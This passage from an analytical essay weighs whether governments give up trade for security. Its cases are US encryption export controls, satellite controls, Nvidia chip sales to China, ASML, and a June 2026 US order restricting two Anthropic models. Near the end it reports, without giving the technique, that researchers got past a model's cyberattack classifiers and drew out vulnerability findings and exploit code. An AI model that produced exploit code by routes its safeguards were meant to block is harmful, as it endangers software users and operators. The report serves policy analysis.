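2. share datasets and computing power on European soil;
3. train people in every stage of building a model;
4. buy some open-source AI for government, and practise switching between suppliers;
5. agree in advance what kind of disruption would trigger an emergency effort.

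A coalition of willing countries would start without waiting for the whole EU. Singapore's SEA-LION programme, which adapts American and Chinese open-weight models, is cited as an example of how a small state can build this skill.

The comparison with Japan makes the plan look stronger than it is. Even a crude nuclear bomb can deter an enemy, but a "good enough" AI model might keep public services running and still leave Europe open to cyberattack. Plutonium also keeps for decades, whereas an AI team would need new open-weight models and chips to stay close to the frontier. If Washington and Beijing both stopped the release of such models, Europe's reserve would soon be out of date. Japan's nuclear latency was not wholly independent either, since Japan needed American consent to reprocess American uranium.

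Urenco and Eurodif are a closer precedent for European bargaining power. They gave customers a real alternative to American enrichment, although this required working plants. AI latency, the ability to build a substitute later, would be cheaper and offer less protection, but it could still make a European threat more believable. In the earlier example, shutting out a lab costs Europeans $14 billion a year and the lab $7 billion. A substitute that recovered $10 billion would cut the European loss to $4 billion but leave the lab's loss unchanged. Europeans could carry out the threat more easily, but it would hurt the lab no more than before, so it would do little to win a demand that Washington believed would make it lose a military lead.

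## Encryption: export controls that gave way to commercial pressure

For about fifty years the United States restricted exports of encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Its intelligence agencies depended on reading foreign communications and feared that American encryption products would stop them. In 2000 the government lifted most of the restrictions. The reversal is a harder test of the argument's third premise than the nuclear cases, because private companies owned the technology and were losing a fast-growing foreign market.

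### Why encryption counted as a weapon

After 1945 armed forces and governments bought nearly all cryptographic equipment. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) compares the status of cryptography then with that of nuclear energy. The State Department put cryptographic equipment on the munitions list, which covers military goods that companies need a licence to export. The department took its advice mainly from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Diffie co-invented public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. He and Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that campaigned against the controls, so they were not neutral.

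The munitions list was much stricter than the Commerce Department's list of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study requested by Congress, describes the differences. The State Department could take as long as it liked over a munitions licence and refuse it on very general grounds, and no court could review the decision. For dual-use goods, the law made officials consider foreign availability, meaning the extent to which buyers can get an equivalent product from a supplier that the control does not reach. Officials could ignore foreign availability for munitions, so they could block a sale even if the customer would buy the same thing elsewhere.

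In the 1970s encryption began to spread beyond governments. IBM developed the method that became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, and academics published the first work on public-key systems. The NSA hoped for legal power over cryptographic research, like the power the Energy Department claimed over atomic secrets. But the expert committee it was counting on proposed only that researchers submit papers voluntarily, which left export control as the agency's main tool.

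The National Research Council found that the controls had two purposes. The first was to delay the spread of strong encryption, which senior intelligence officials accepted they could not prevent forever. The second was to let the government inspect and influence commercial products, since companies had to show officials any product they wanted to export.

### Weak keys abroad and at home

The strength of a well-designed encryption system depends on the length of its key in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion values and a 56-bit key, the length used in DES, has about 65,000 times as many.

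In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, that products with keys of up to 40 bits would get quick export approval. A personal computer of the time could find such a key in about a month. That was poor protection for a company's product plans, but Diffie and Landau point out that even weak encryption would hamper the NSA if enough people used it. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record, too little time to break a key first. By January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could find a 40-bit key in eight days with an $83,000 computer.

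The US government made exceptions where strong encryption served its own interests. Banks could buy encryption products of any strength for moving money, and American companies could usually get licences to use stronger encryption in their foreign offices.

No law limited the encryption companies could sell inside the United States, but the typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and a second version cost money to market and support. Many therefore sold the weak, exportable version to everyone. Netscape offered Americans a boxed browser with 128-bit encryption, but far more of them used the downloadable version, which had to meet the export rules. Bradford counts this preference for a single worldwide product among the conditions for the Brussels effect. Here it extended the effect of an export rule to the exporter's own market. The FBI told the National Research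 Council that the controls might well have slowed the sale of encryption at home. Part of their value to the government was therefore in domestic policing, which is unrelated to military rivalry.

### Clipper and the move to the Commerce Department

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called Clipper, a chip that would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Federal agencies would keep copies of the keys and release them to police who had a court order. Companies could export the chip, but few customers wanted it. Foreign buyers in particular had little reason to choose telephones whose keys the American government held.

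The administration still sought access to encryption keys, but on new terms. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain the key. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* notes that many of the old conditions still applied after the transfer and that the Justice Department gained a vote on policy. Diffie and Landau add that the State Department's licensing staff also moved to Commerce.

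President Clinton's order held that exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). The order also waived the Commerce Department's usual duty to consider foreign availability. In 1996 Washington was still willing to lose sales to foreign competitors to maintain its controls. This weighs against the description of this transfer in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (Cody, 2026) as an admission that nobody could contain published mathematics.

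### How much the controls cost

The National Research Council could not estimate the size of the market affected by export controls to within a factor of 100. Its figures ranged from several hundred million dollars a year, counting only specialised security products, to tens of billions, counting every computer and program that might include encryption. Few customers bought a word processor for its encryption, but some would reject one without it, and the company then lost the whole sale. A customer who expected trouble with licences might never contact an American company, and nobody would record that loss.

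| Estimate | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| National Computer Security Association, for 1993 | $160 million | Known losses |
| Business Software Alliance, 1993 | $6–9 billion | Revenue at risk |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | $3–6 billion | Encryption products, in the year 2000 |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | $30–60 billion | Computer systems sold with them, in the year 2000 |
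| Economic Strategy Institute, April 1998 | $35–96 billion | Losses to the whole economy over five years |
| Economic Strategy Institute, May 1998 | $9 billion | Encryption makers' lost sales over five years |

The industry paid for some of the most alarming figures. Thirteen large technology companies, including IBM and AT&T, sponsored the Computer Systems Policy Project's study. A newspaper item, *Encryption Sales Ban Costs U.S. $60 Billion*, reported the top of the study's range as the expected loss.

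The Economic Strategy Institute's estimate had the most impact in 1998. The Independent's *Costly US policy on encryption control* said that the estimate strengthened the case of those who opposed the controls. *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B* (Gillogly, 1998) reported that its main author, Erik Olbeter, called it the first systematic calculation from outside the technology industry, though neither that article nor *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*, a news item circulated by McCullagh (1998), names a sponsor. The total included indirect losses, such as those of companies that avoided cheaper computer networks because they thought them insecure, and less than half of it came from lost exports of encryption. The institute's figure for encryption makers alone, reported in *U.S. Encryption Policy Could Cost Companies $9 Billion* (Metzger, 1998), was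 between a tenth and a quarter of the estimated total.

Lost sales also overstate the harm to a country, because workers and capital can move to other uses. The Congressional Research Service (2000) estimated the recent cost of American export controls in general at $500 million to $14 billion. The institute's lower estimate averages $7 billion a year for encryption alone. Even its higher estimate, about $19 billion a year, was about 0.2 per cent of national income.

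So Washington did accept lost sales to protect its intelligence, as we would expect from the third premise. But for most of those fifty years, the losses were smaller than they later seemed. Diffie and Landau observe that a ban in 1950 cost companies little because they had few foreign customers. And in the 1990s the security agencies told the National Research Council that the controls did not hurt American companies' foreign sales. Officials who believed this were not knowingly trading money for security. Companies may have helped mislead them, since several complained to the council only in confidence because they feared that open criticism would hurt their next licence application.

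### The retreat of 1998 to 2000

The administration relaxed the controls in stages. In 1998 it allowed companies to export 56-bit products to most destinations without key recovery, and stronger products to insurers, health organisations and some online merchants. On 16 September 1999 Vice President Al Gore announced that key length would largely stop mattering. Under the rules of 14 January 2000, once officials had reviewed a product, companies could export it at any strength to private customers in all but seven countries, which Washington accused of supporting terrorism. They could also export retail products to foreign governments. In July the administration announced that it would drop most remaining restrictions for the EU's 15 members and eight other countries.

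Some controls survived. Companies still had to submit products for review and report many of their sales. They also needed a licence to sell governments outside the favoured countries equipment that protects large communications networks. Diffie and Landau note that national communication systems were the NSA's main target, and call the rules a clever compromise between business and intelligence.

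The government now refused few licence applications. In the 2000 financial year, the Bureau of Export Administration approved 842 applications worth about $1.9 billion, denied nine worth about $3 million, and returned 243 worth $160 million without a decision. But these figures leave out companies that did not apply because they expected a refusal. The National Research Council had already found the same problem in the agencies' claim that they approved nearly everything.

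### What changed Washington's mind

The National Research Council's report supported the critics, and officials could not easily dismiss it. Thirteen of the panel's 16 members had security clearances, and many had served in government. The panel concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the drawbacks and recommended letting companies export DES easily. But it wanted to relax the controls gradually, not abolish them. The report had no immediate effect, and the administration pursued key recovery for two more years.

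Foreign competition had become harder to deny by 1999. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 used methods stronger than DES. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), who attempted the same task later in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, say the argument over export controls prompted the 1999 count. Americans for Computer Privacy paid for part of the 1999 count. The Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* describes the group as a coalition of more than 100 companies and associations, including Intel, Microsoft and Sun.

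A count of products gives a tiny company's program the same weight as a bestseller, so it does not measure sales. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign products to be as good as American ones on average. Three years earlier, the National Research Council had read the manuals of several foreign products and found serious mistakes. One British product, for example, accepted a one-character key. The council did not think American products were any better on average. More important, it found that very few foreign companies built encryption into general software, where most people would use it.

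The German company Brokat is better evidence of commercial damage than the total. It began by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. Within about four years it had half of the European market for internet banking software, and encryption brought in a tenth of its revenue or less. The ban had helped Brokat enter a much larger business than the one Washington was trying to control. Other foreign sellers used their websites to warn customers about American red tape and weak keys.

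The export controls also faced a threat in the courts. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program and wanted to publish it online. In February 1995 he sued the State Department, arguing that the licence requirement violated the constitutional right to free speech. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in 1996 that source code, the form in which programmers write software, is speech. A federal appeals court also found for Bernstein in May 1999. It later withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the new export rules then gave the government grounds to have the case dropped. Diffie and Landau think officials were relieved to avoid the Supreme Court, but the government might have won, since another judge had rejected a similar claim in 1996. The case probably helps explain why the 2000 rules made special provision for source code more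 than why Washington freed commercial products, since the companies selling those products did not claim to be publishing anything.

Congress was closer to forcing the administration to loosen the controls. In 1999 five committees of the House of Representatives approved versions of a bill to free encryption exports, although the armed services and intelligence committees made theirs much more restrictive. By changing the rules itself, the administration kept the power to change them again. Gore was also running for president and needed support in Silicon Valley.

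Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, tried to separate such causes by asking people who took part why the government gave up holding copies of keys. They concluded that the industry's warning that the policy would limit its growth abroad was decisive. This finding covers only one part of the controls. Just over a fifth of the 55 people they approached agreed to an interview, and former officials and campaigners had reputations to protect. Still, the finding fits the order of events, since the administration retreated as a coalition of companies and a growing number of legislators turned against it.

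### Europe's part in the reversal

American allies had for years controlled encryption exports less strictly than the United States did. In 1991 the Western countries that coordinated their export controls during the Cold War agreed to lift controls on mass-market encryption software, but the United States kept its own rules (Koops 2005, *Crypto Law Survey*). In 1998 Washington tried to close this gap. It persuaded the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the successor to that Cold War group, to exempt mass-market products only if their keys had 64 bits or fewer.

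This arrangement resembled the cartel of nuclear suppliers but was weaker, because each member applied the list at its own discretion. Then a report for the European Parliament described Echelon, an interception network run by the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. Many Europeans concluded that the American government was spying on their companies, and their own governments lost interest in helping it keep encryption weak.

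In June 2000 the EU ended its controls on encryption exports between members and to close partners, and the United States announced matching rules the next month. Europe's decision came too late to have caused the American reform of January, and at most it explains the extra concessions of July. Influence also ran the other way. *EU To Copy US Crypto “Open Export” Rules* (Webster, 2000) reported in April that the EU was expected to follow the American changes.

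Europe won those concessions as a rival supplier and never threatened to close its market to American software. Its companies gained an advantage because their governments had stopped restricting them. The EU has little leverage of this kind in AI because it has no leading lab to free from restrictions.

### Did commerce win, or had the controls stopped working?

Both explanations fit the earlier model, but they involve different terms. Suppose free exports would destroy intelligence worth $10 billion a year if foreigners had no other source of strong encryption. A ban that loses American companies $1 billion in profit is then worth keeping. It stops being worth keeping if the lost profit grows to $12 billion. The same is true if the loss stays at $1 billion but foreign suppliers would serve 95 per cent of the buyers anyway, because the ban then protects intelligence worth only $500 million.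 In the 1990s the market grew and foreign supply improved at the same time.

The controls had never worked against the most important targets. Major powers designed their own encryption, and the National Research Council accepted that some of it was unbreakable for practical purposes. But the controls did keep encryption out of the ordinary software that everyone else used. They were still doing so in 1996, when the Commerce Department and the NSA could not find a single foreign-made general-purpose program with encryption.

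Two developments then weakened the export controls. Online shopping and banking made customers want encryption by default, and programmers around the world began to write software together and publish the source code, so foreigners could add encryption to an American operating system exported without it. The programmer Philip Zimmermann had already shown how hard it was to keep software in the country. PGP, his free email encryption program, spread around the world in the early 1990s, and MIT's publishing house printed the code as a book in a typeface that computers could scan. Prosecutors dropped their investigation of Zimmermann in 1996 without giving a reason.

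Yet the controls had not failed completely by 2000. American companies still dominated the market for browsers and operating systems, so a ban on strong encryption in those products would still have affected millions of people. The Bureau of Export Administration claimed as late as 2001 that controls could be "very effective" because a small group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption. The bureau was defending its own programme, but its point about market concentration was reasonable. Commercial pressure therefore seems to have prevailed somewhat before the controls became useless, and mainly in the products where they were losing value fastest. The government kept restricting sales that mattered more to the NSA.

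The strategic harm of withholding the product, which the model calls δ, had also risen, so by the end there were security arguments both for and against the controls. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but companies would not build strong security into it while they could not export it. American businesses were exposed to foreign spies for the same reason. The National Research Council also warned that if foreign companies took over the market, the NSA would lose the detailed knowledge of products that licensing gave it.

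The new policy survived the attacks of 11 September 2001. Senator Judd Gregg called for controls on encryption, but neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress supported the idea, and he dropped it within weeks. Diffie and Landau, in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, explain that the NSA had approved the reforms of 2000 knowing it would be unable to read some messages. But terrorism was not a contest for military supremacy, and nobody had expected encryption controls to decide one. The controls protected a valuable flow of intelligence, so their defeat is weak evidence of how a government would behave if it thought military supremacy was at stake.

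### Communications satellites

Satellite controls moved in the opposite direction. In the late 1990s members of Congress accused American satellite makers of helping China improve its rockets during investigations of failed launches. Congress moved commercial communications satellites from the Commerce Department's list to the munitions list, effective March 1999, and even sales to allies then needed the same kind of licence as weapons. European makers began to advertise satellites that customers could launch on cheaper Chinese rockets because they contained no American parts subject to these controls.

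By the industry's figures, American companies' share of world revenue from making satellites fell from just over 60 per cent in the late 1990s to just over 40 per cent by the mid-2000s. The companies blamed export licences, but demand also collapsed when the telecommunications boom ended, and European makers were merging and improving their products. Customers ordered only a few dozen large commercial satellites in a good year, so a handful of contracts could move the share by several percentage points. The advertisements show that some buyers wanted to avoid American rules, but they don't show how many did.

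A law that President Obama signed in January 2013 allowed the government to take most of these satellites off the munitions list, and the new rules took effect in late 2014. Exports to China stayed banned. The satellite case shows that capable foreign competitors can undermine a control even when the product, unlike encryption software, is hard to copy. But Congress took about 14 years to respond, while the encryption rules of 2000 came only a few years after the industry's main campaign. The link with China probably made the satellite controls harder to give up.

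### How far AI resembles encryption

Criticizing the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, Cody compares AI with encryption and argues that governments can control chips, which are physical objects, but cannot contain a trained model, which is a file. This is right about open-weight models. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, though controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

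Even an open-weight model is less portable in practice than an encryption program. Any personal computer could run PGP, whereas the largest open-weight models need expensive servers with advanced chips. A country that has the model's weights but lacks the chips can serve only a limited number of users.

The best closed models differ more from encryption software, because a lab hosts them in its own data centres, while a company that exported encryption software gave the customer a working copy. In early 1996 the National Research Council could find no official document that settled whether a company exported a program when it put the file online or when a foreigner downloaded it. Foreigners can use a hosted model without any copy of the file crossing a border. The government therefore has a control point that it lacked with encryption, unless someone steals the weights or another supplier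 offers something as good.

Encryption also differs from AI in that it only has to be strong enough. Once a foreign bank had a sound 128-bit product, a stronger American one would have added almost nothing. A Chinese AI model that is a few months behind is only a partial substitute, at least in cybersecurity. Foreign availability weakened the encryption controls because the substitutes were complete. It would weaken controls on frontier AI more slowly, and perhaps not at all for the uses that worry governments most.

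The 40-bit products are a warning for any lab that hopes to sell an older or weaker model abroad while keeping its best at home. Corporate customers treated the strong American version as the standard and the export version as defective, and foreign companies used that weakness in their advertising. A lab could probably run two versions more cheaply than a 1990s software company could, because it has no boxed products to manufacture and can update both versions itself. But foreign customers would still know they were getting the weaker model, and some would look for another supplier.

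## AI chips: American sales to China given up and partly restored

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. No other government is known to have given up an AI market this large. Jensen Huang, who ran the leading chip designer Nvidia until November 2026, estimated the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift's summary of a November 2025 earnings call. That is about 0.16 per cent of American national income, close to the highest estimate for the encryption controls.

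Like the nuclear and encryption controls, the chip controls show how much trade a government will give up for security. They do not test market leverage directly, because no foreign regulator had asked anything of Washington.

### From the first controls to the H20

The 2022 rules kept Nvidia from selling its best AI chips in China by limiting how fast a chip could compute and exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions that exchanged data more slowly. The Commerce Department banned those in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed a much weaker chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. The controls have expanded "in fits and starts" ever since, as the law firm Morrison Foerster puts it in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

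At first these rules limited the performance of the chips Nvidia could sell, but not the number. Its revenue from Chinese customers doubled in the year to January 2025. In April 2025, the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 as well. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on its stocks and supplier contracts for the chip, which was designed only for China, according to its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. Selling some of the stock outside China recovered only $180 million, according to Fortune (2025). In the earlier model, a seller can leave a market cheaply if it can resell the same product elsewhere, but Nvidia could hardly do that with the H20.

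The table combines the annual figures in Nvidia's *Segment Information* with the figures it filed for the quarter to April 2026. "China" means customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong.

| Period | Position of the controls | China revenue | Total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | Slower versions allowed, then banned | $12.3bn | $60.9bn | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | H20 on sale without a licence | $25.0bn | $130.5bn | 19% |
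| February–April 2025 | H20 needs a licence from April | $9.7bn | $44.1bn | 22% |
| May 2025–January 2026 | A few licensed H20 sales | $10.0bn | $171.9bn | 6% |
| February–April 2026 | First H200 licences, no sales yet | $4.6bn | $81.6bn | 6% |

Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region* puts the company's China revenue at $5.8 billion for the year to January 2023, when the controls began. This figure is not comparable with the table because it counts customers by billing address. For the year to January 2025, that method gives $17.1 billion instead of $25.0 billion.

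### How Nvidia absorbed the loss

In the year to January 2026, Nvidia's revenue from China fell by $5.4 billion, while its revenue from everywhere else rose by about $91 billion. The H20 charge was less than 4 per cent of that year's $120 billion net profit. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier.

The fall in sales understates what Nvidia gave up, because the Chinese market would probably have grown too. If China had kept its 19 per cent share of Nvidia's sales, Nvidia would have sold about $47 billion of products there in the year to January 2026 instead of $20 billion. But Nvidia could not have made all those extra chips. According to VectorShift's summary, supply was short and cloud companies had sold all their capacity, so some of the chips China might have bought went to other customers.

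The table may also overstate how much of the Chinese market Nvidia lost. Data-centre companies in South-East Asia buy Nvidia chips and rent them to Chinese customers, and a count by customers' headquarters leaves out those sales unless the data-centre company is itself Chinese. Critics cited in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) think as much as 20 per cent of Nvidia's revenue comes from demand linked to China, which would mean that much of the trade had moved abroad.

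### Licences for a share of the money

The ban on the H20 lasted about three months. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration told Nvidia in the summer of 2025 that it could resume sales. In August it announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD would hand over 15 per cent of the proceeds. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said later that month that the government had published no regulation implementing this. She thought Nvidia might sell up to $5 billion in H20s the next quarter if political tensions eased, according to a second Fortune report (2025). Nvidia eventually earned about $60 million under the licences for these sales.

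The next concession involved the H200, a chip that does more than six times as many calculations per second as the H20. After meeting Xi Jinping in late 2025, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy it. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider applications case by case, subject to security conditions. The chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, had to pass through the United States for inspection, and Nvidia paid a 25 per cent import tariff on them before sending them to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government charged a tariff on imports instead.

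Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Yet in July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" to China so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

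### Nvidia's case for selling

Huang had lobbied for the H200 decision for months. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". The argument is that Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia would buy from Chinese chipmakers, which could then pay for better designs. Programmers would write software for those chips, and the Chinese makers would eventually compete with Nvidia in other countries too. The White House makes a similar argument for exports to friendly countries, saying that market share is itself a form of power. According to VectorShift, Nvidia told investors in February 2026 that Chinese competitors were making progress with the help of recent stock-market listings.

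Supporters of the controls reply that an H200 helps a Chinese lab immediately, while a stronger Chinese chip industry is years away. They want to deny those labs computing power and preserve the American lead. Sales would slow China's chipmakers only if the Chinese government let its companies keep relying on Nvidia, and it has subsidised a domestic chip industry since well before 2022.

The controls are also less effective than their terms suggest. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, suggests that the training may have happened in data centres outside China. If Chinese labs can already use better chips abroad, a ban on selling them H200s protects less of the American lead.

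### Chips that Beijing turned away

In July 2025, the US government let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China, and the same month China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security flaws in the chip. Large orders never came. According to VectorShift's summary, H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025 because of geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition.

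Chinese companies found the H200 harder to refuse than the H20, because it was much stronger and they were short of computing power. Beijing still rationed it. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August 2026, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). American licences are thought to have allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while some 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

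So China was giving up trade too. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. This is partly ordinary industrial policy, and nobody outside the Chinese leadership can say how much of it is about security. But Beijing accepted slower progress for its AI companies in return for less dependence on the United States.

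China's refusal counts against Huang's argument, since selling chips cannot keep a country dependent if its government rejects them. He could answer that Washington had become an unreliable supplier by blocking the H20 and then releasing it within three months. Customers of American uranium enrichment had looked for other suppliers after less provocation.

China also uses its market much as the EU does. Its antitrust regulators have made a preliminary finding that Nvidia broke the terms on which they approved an earlier takeover, according to Game Industry Library's summary of Nvidia's annual report. The finding concerns Nvidia's sale of weaker chips to China, which American law required. Nvidia could not satisfy both governments and continued to obey the American one.

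### The position in late 2026

On 17 November 2026 Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China and had no plans for more. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the quarter to October, about 2 per cent of its revenue. Kress gave no reason. Beijing's refusals may explain the decision, or Nvidia may have become more cautious. Huang had resigned the week before, amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. On the day of Kress's announcement, Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls.

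The day before, the Commerce Department had issued the rule that restricts remote access to American chips. A data centre anywhere now needs a licence to obtain these chips if it provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. The investment bank Jefferies estimates that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year, which is as much as Huang thought the whole Chinese market was worth. Kress expects no overall loss, because customers are waiting for Nvidia's newest chips.

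The same rule formally abolished most of the Biden administration's worldwide limits on chip exports, along with a related control on AI models. The Trump administration had stopped enforcing those limits in May 2025 after protests from industry and allies. Over 18 months, it gave way to commercial pressure on exports to allies and, after some hesitation, tightened its policy on China.

Officials disagreed about that policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, although the Commerce Department issued it. The treasury secretary had just accused Commerce of acting too late against Megaspeed. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Commerce might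 have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, but left their dispute over AI chips unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Different departments seem to have placed different values on military advantage, whereas the model treats a government as a single decision-maker with one value.

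### ASML and the Netherlands

Under American pressure, the Dutch government has withheld permission since 2019 for ASML to export its most advanced products, extreme ultraviolet machines, to China. In September 2023 it began requiring licences for ASML's best machines of the previous type, and it cancelled some of those licences just before the end of the year. Washington separately restricted two older models because they contain American parts, and the Netherlands took over their licensing in 2024.

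China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023 and 41 per cent in 2024, as Chinese chipmakers bought whatever they still could. But ASML lost the chance to sell China its most expensive machines, and its sales figures don't reflect much of that loss. Peter Wennink, who ran the company until 2024, warned as Huang did that China would eventually build its own alternatives. ASML and its shareholders gave up these sales largely to protect an American lead, although the Netherlands also has an interest in keeping advanced weapons from China.

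The Dutch monopoly gave the Netherlands little visible influence over American policy. The Dutch government presented its export controls as its own security decision and did not publicly ask for anything in return. A threat to withhold machines from America's chip suppliers would have been hard to believe, because ASML earns much of its money from TSMC, Samsung and Intel. ASML also makes the light sources for its machines in California, and the Netherlands relies on American military protection.

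The Netherlands did keep some freedom to set looser rules. In November 2026, US senators were still proposing bills to make the Netherlands and Japan match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers, so the two countries had not yet done everything Washington wanted. But the freedom to lag behind American policy is much less than Negele and colleagues hope for when they count ASML among Europe's main sources of leverage.

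China got more from its control of a vital supply than the Netherlands did. In April 2025 it restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, which carmakers and weapons manufacturers need, and some American factories soon ran short. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July that letting H20 sales resume was part of the agreement that restored the supply. Unlike the Netherlands, China had cut off its customers and did not depend on the United States for protection.

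### The price of an exception

The American government received very little money for relaxing its controls. Its 15 per cent share of the licensed H20 sales would have been about $9 million, if the government collected it. The tariff on the H200s sold in the quarter to October was worth at most $600 million. Concern for relations with China, Nvidia's lobbying and the wish to spread American technology probably mattered more than revenue.

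Even so, a share of the revenue is an odd condition for a security control. A payment to the US Treasury does not keep a chip away from the Chinese army, as an inspection might, or make the chip less useful to it. By accepting a payment, the administration treated the security risk as something other benefits could outweigh.

American officials had described advanced chips as a military asset for years, yet they approved H200 sales to ten companies in China, which they regard as their main rival. This does not fit the strong version of the argument, that a government will stop making deals over AI once it sees the technology as a military asset. An ally that asks only for paperwork should find it easier to reach a deal.

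At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75 per cent, a Chinese market of $50 billion a year would yield roughly $37.5 billion in gross profit. Under the earlier model, a government that valued a decisive advantage at $5 trillion and counted only that profit as the benefit of selling would sell if it thought a year's sales lowered its chance of gaining the advantage by less than 0.75 percentage points. Officials who expected a larger effect would refuse, and those who doubted that AI could decide a war would sell even more readily. The H20 and H200 decisions cannot show which of these views prevailed in Washington, so they are weaker evidence of how a government that fully believed in a decisive advantage would act.

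The exception was also limited to older chips, and the administration kept its ban on the newest ones throughout. This fits the weak version, in which a government bargains over products that hardly affect its lead and withholds those that affect it significantly. The line between the two moved a long way, since Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025 and by the following February was licensing a chip more than six times as fast.

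## Government limits on who may use frontier models in 2026

In June 2026 the United States extended its export controls from chips to finished AI models with an order covering Anthropic's two newest, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known American export control on a particular frontier model. The order lasted 18 days. In October China proposed export controls on its largest models.

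No foreign regulator had demanded anything in either case, so neither government had to choose between accepting a regulator's terms and losing a market. The two episodes are still evidence of how readily these governments will cut off foreign customers and whether the labs obey.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block apparent requests for help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

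Within three days, researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. About 24 hours later, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. His letter required a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

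The US government's letter arrived at 5:21 on Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from all customers and left its older ones on sale. It complied at once, but called the order a misunderstanding and objected that one narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people.

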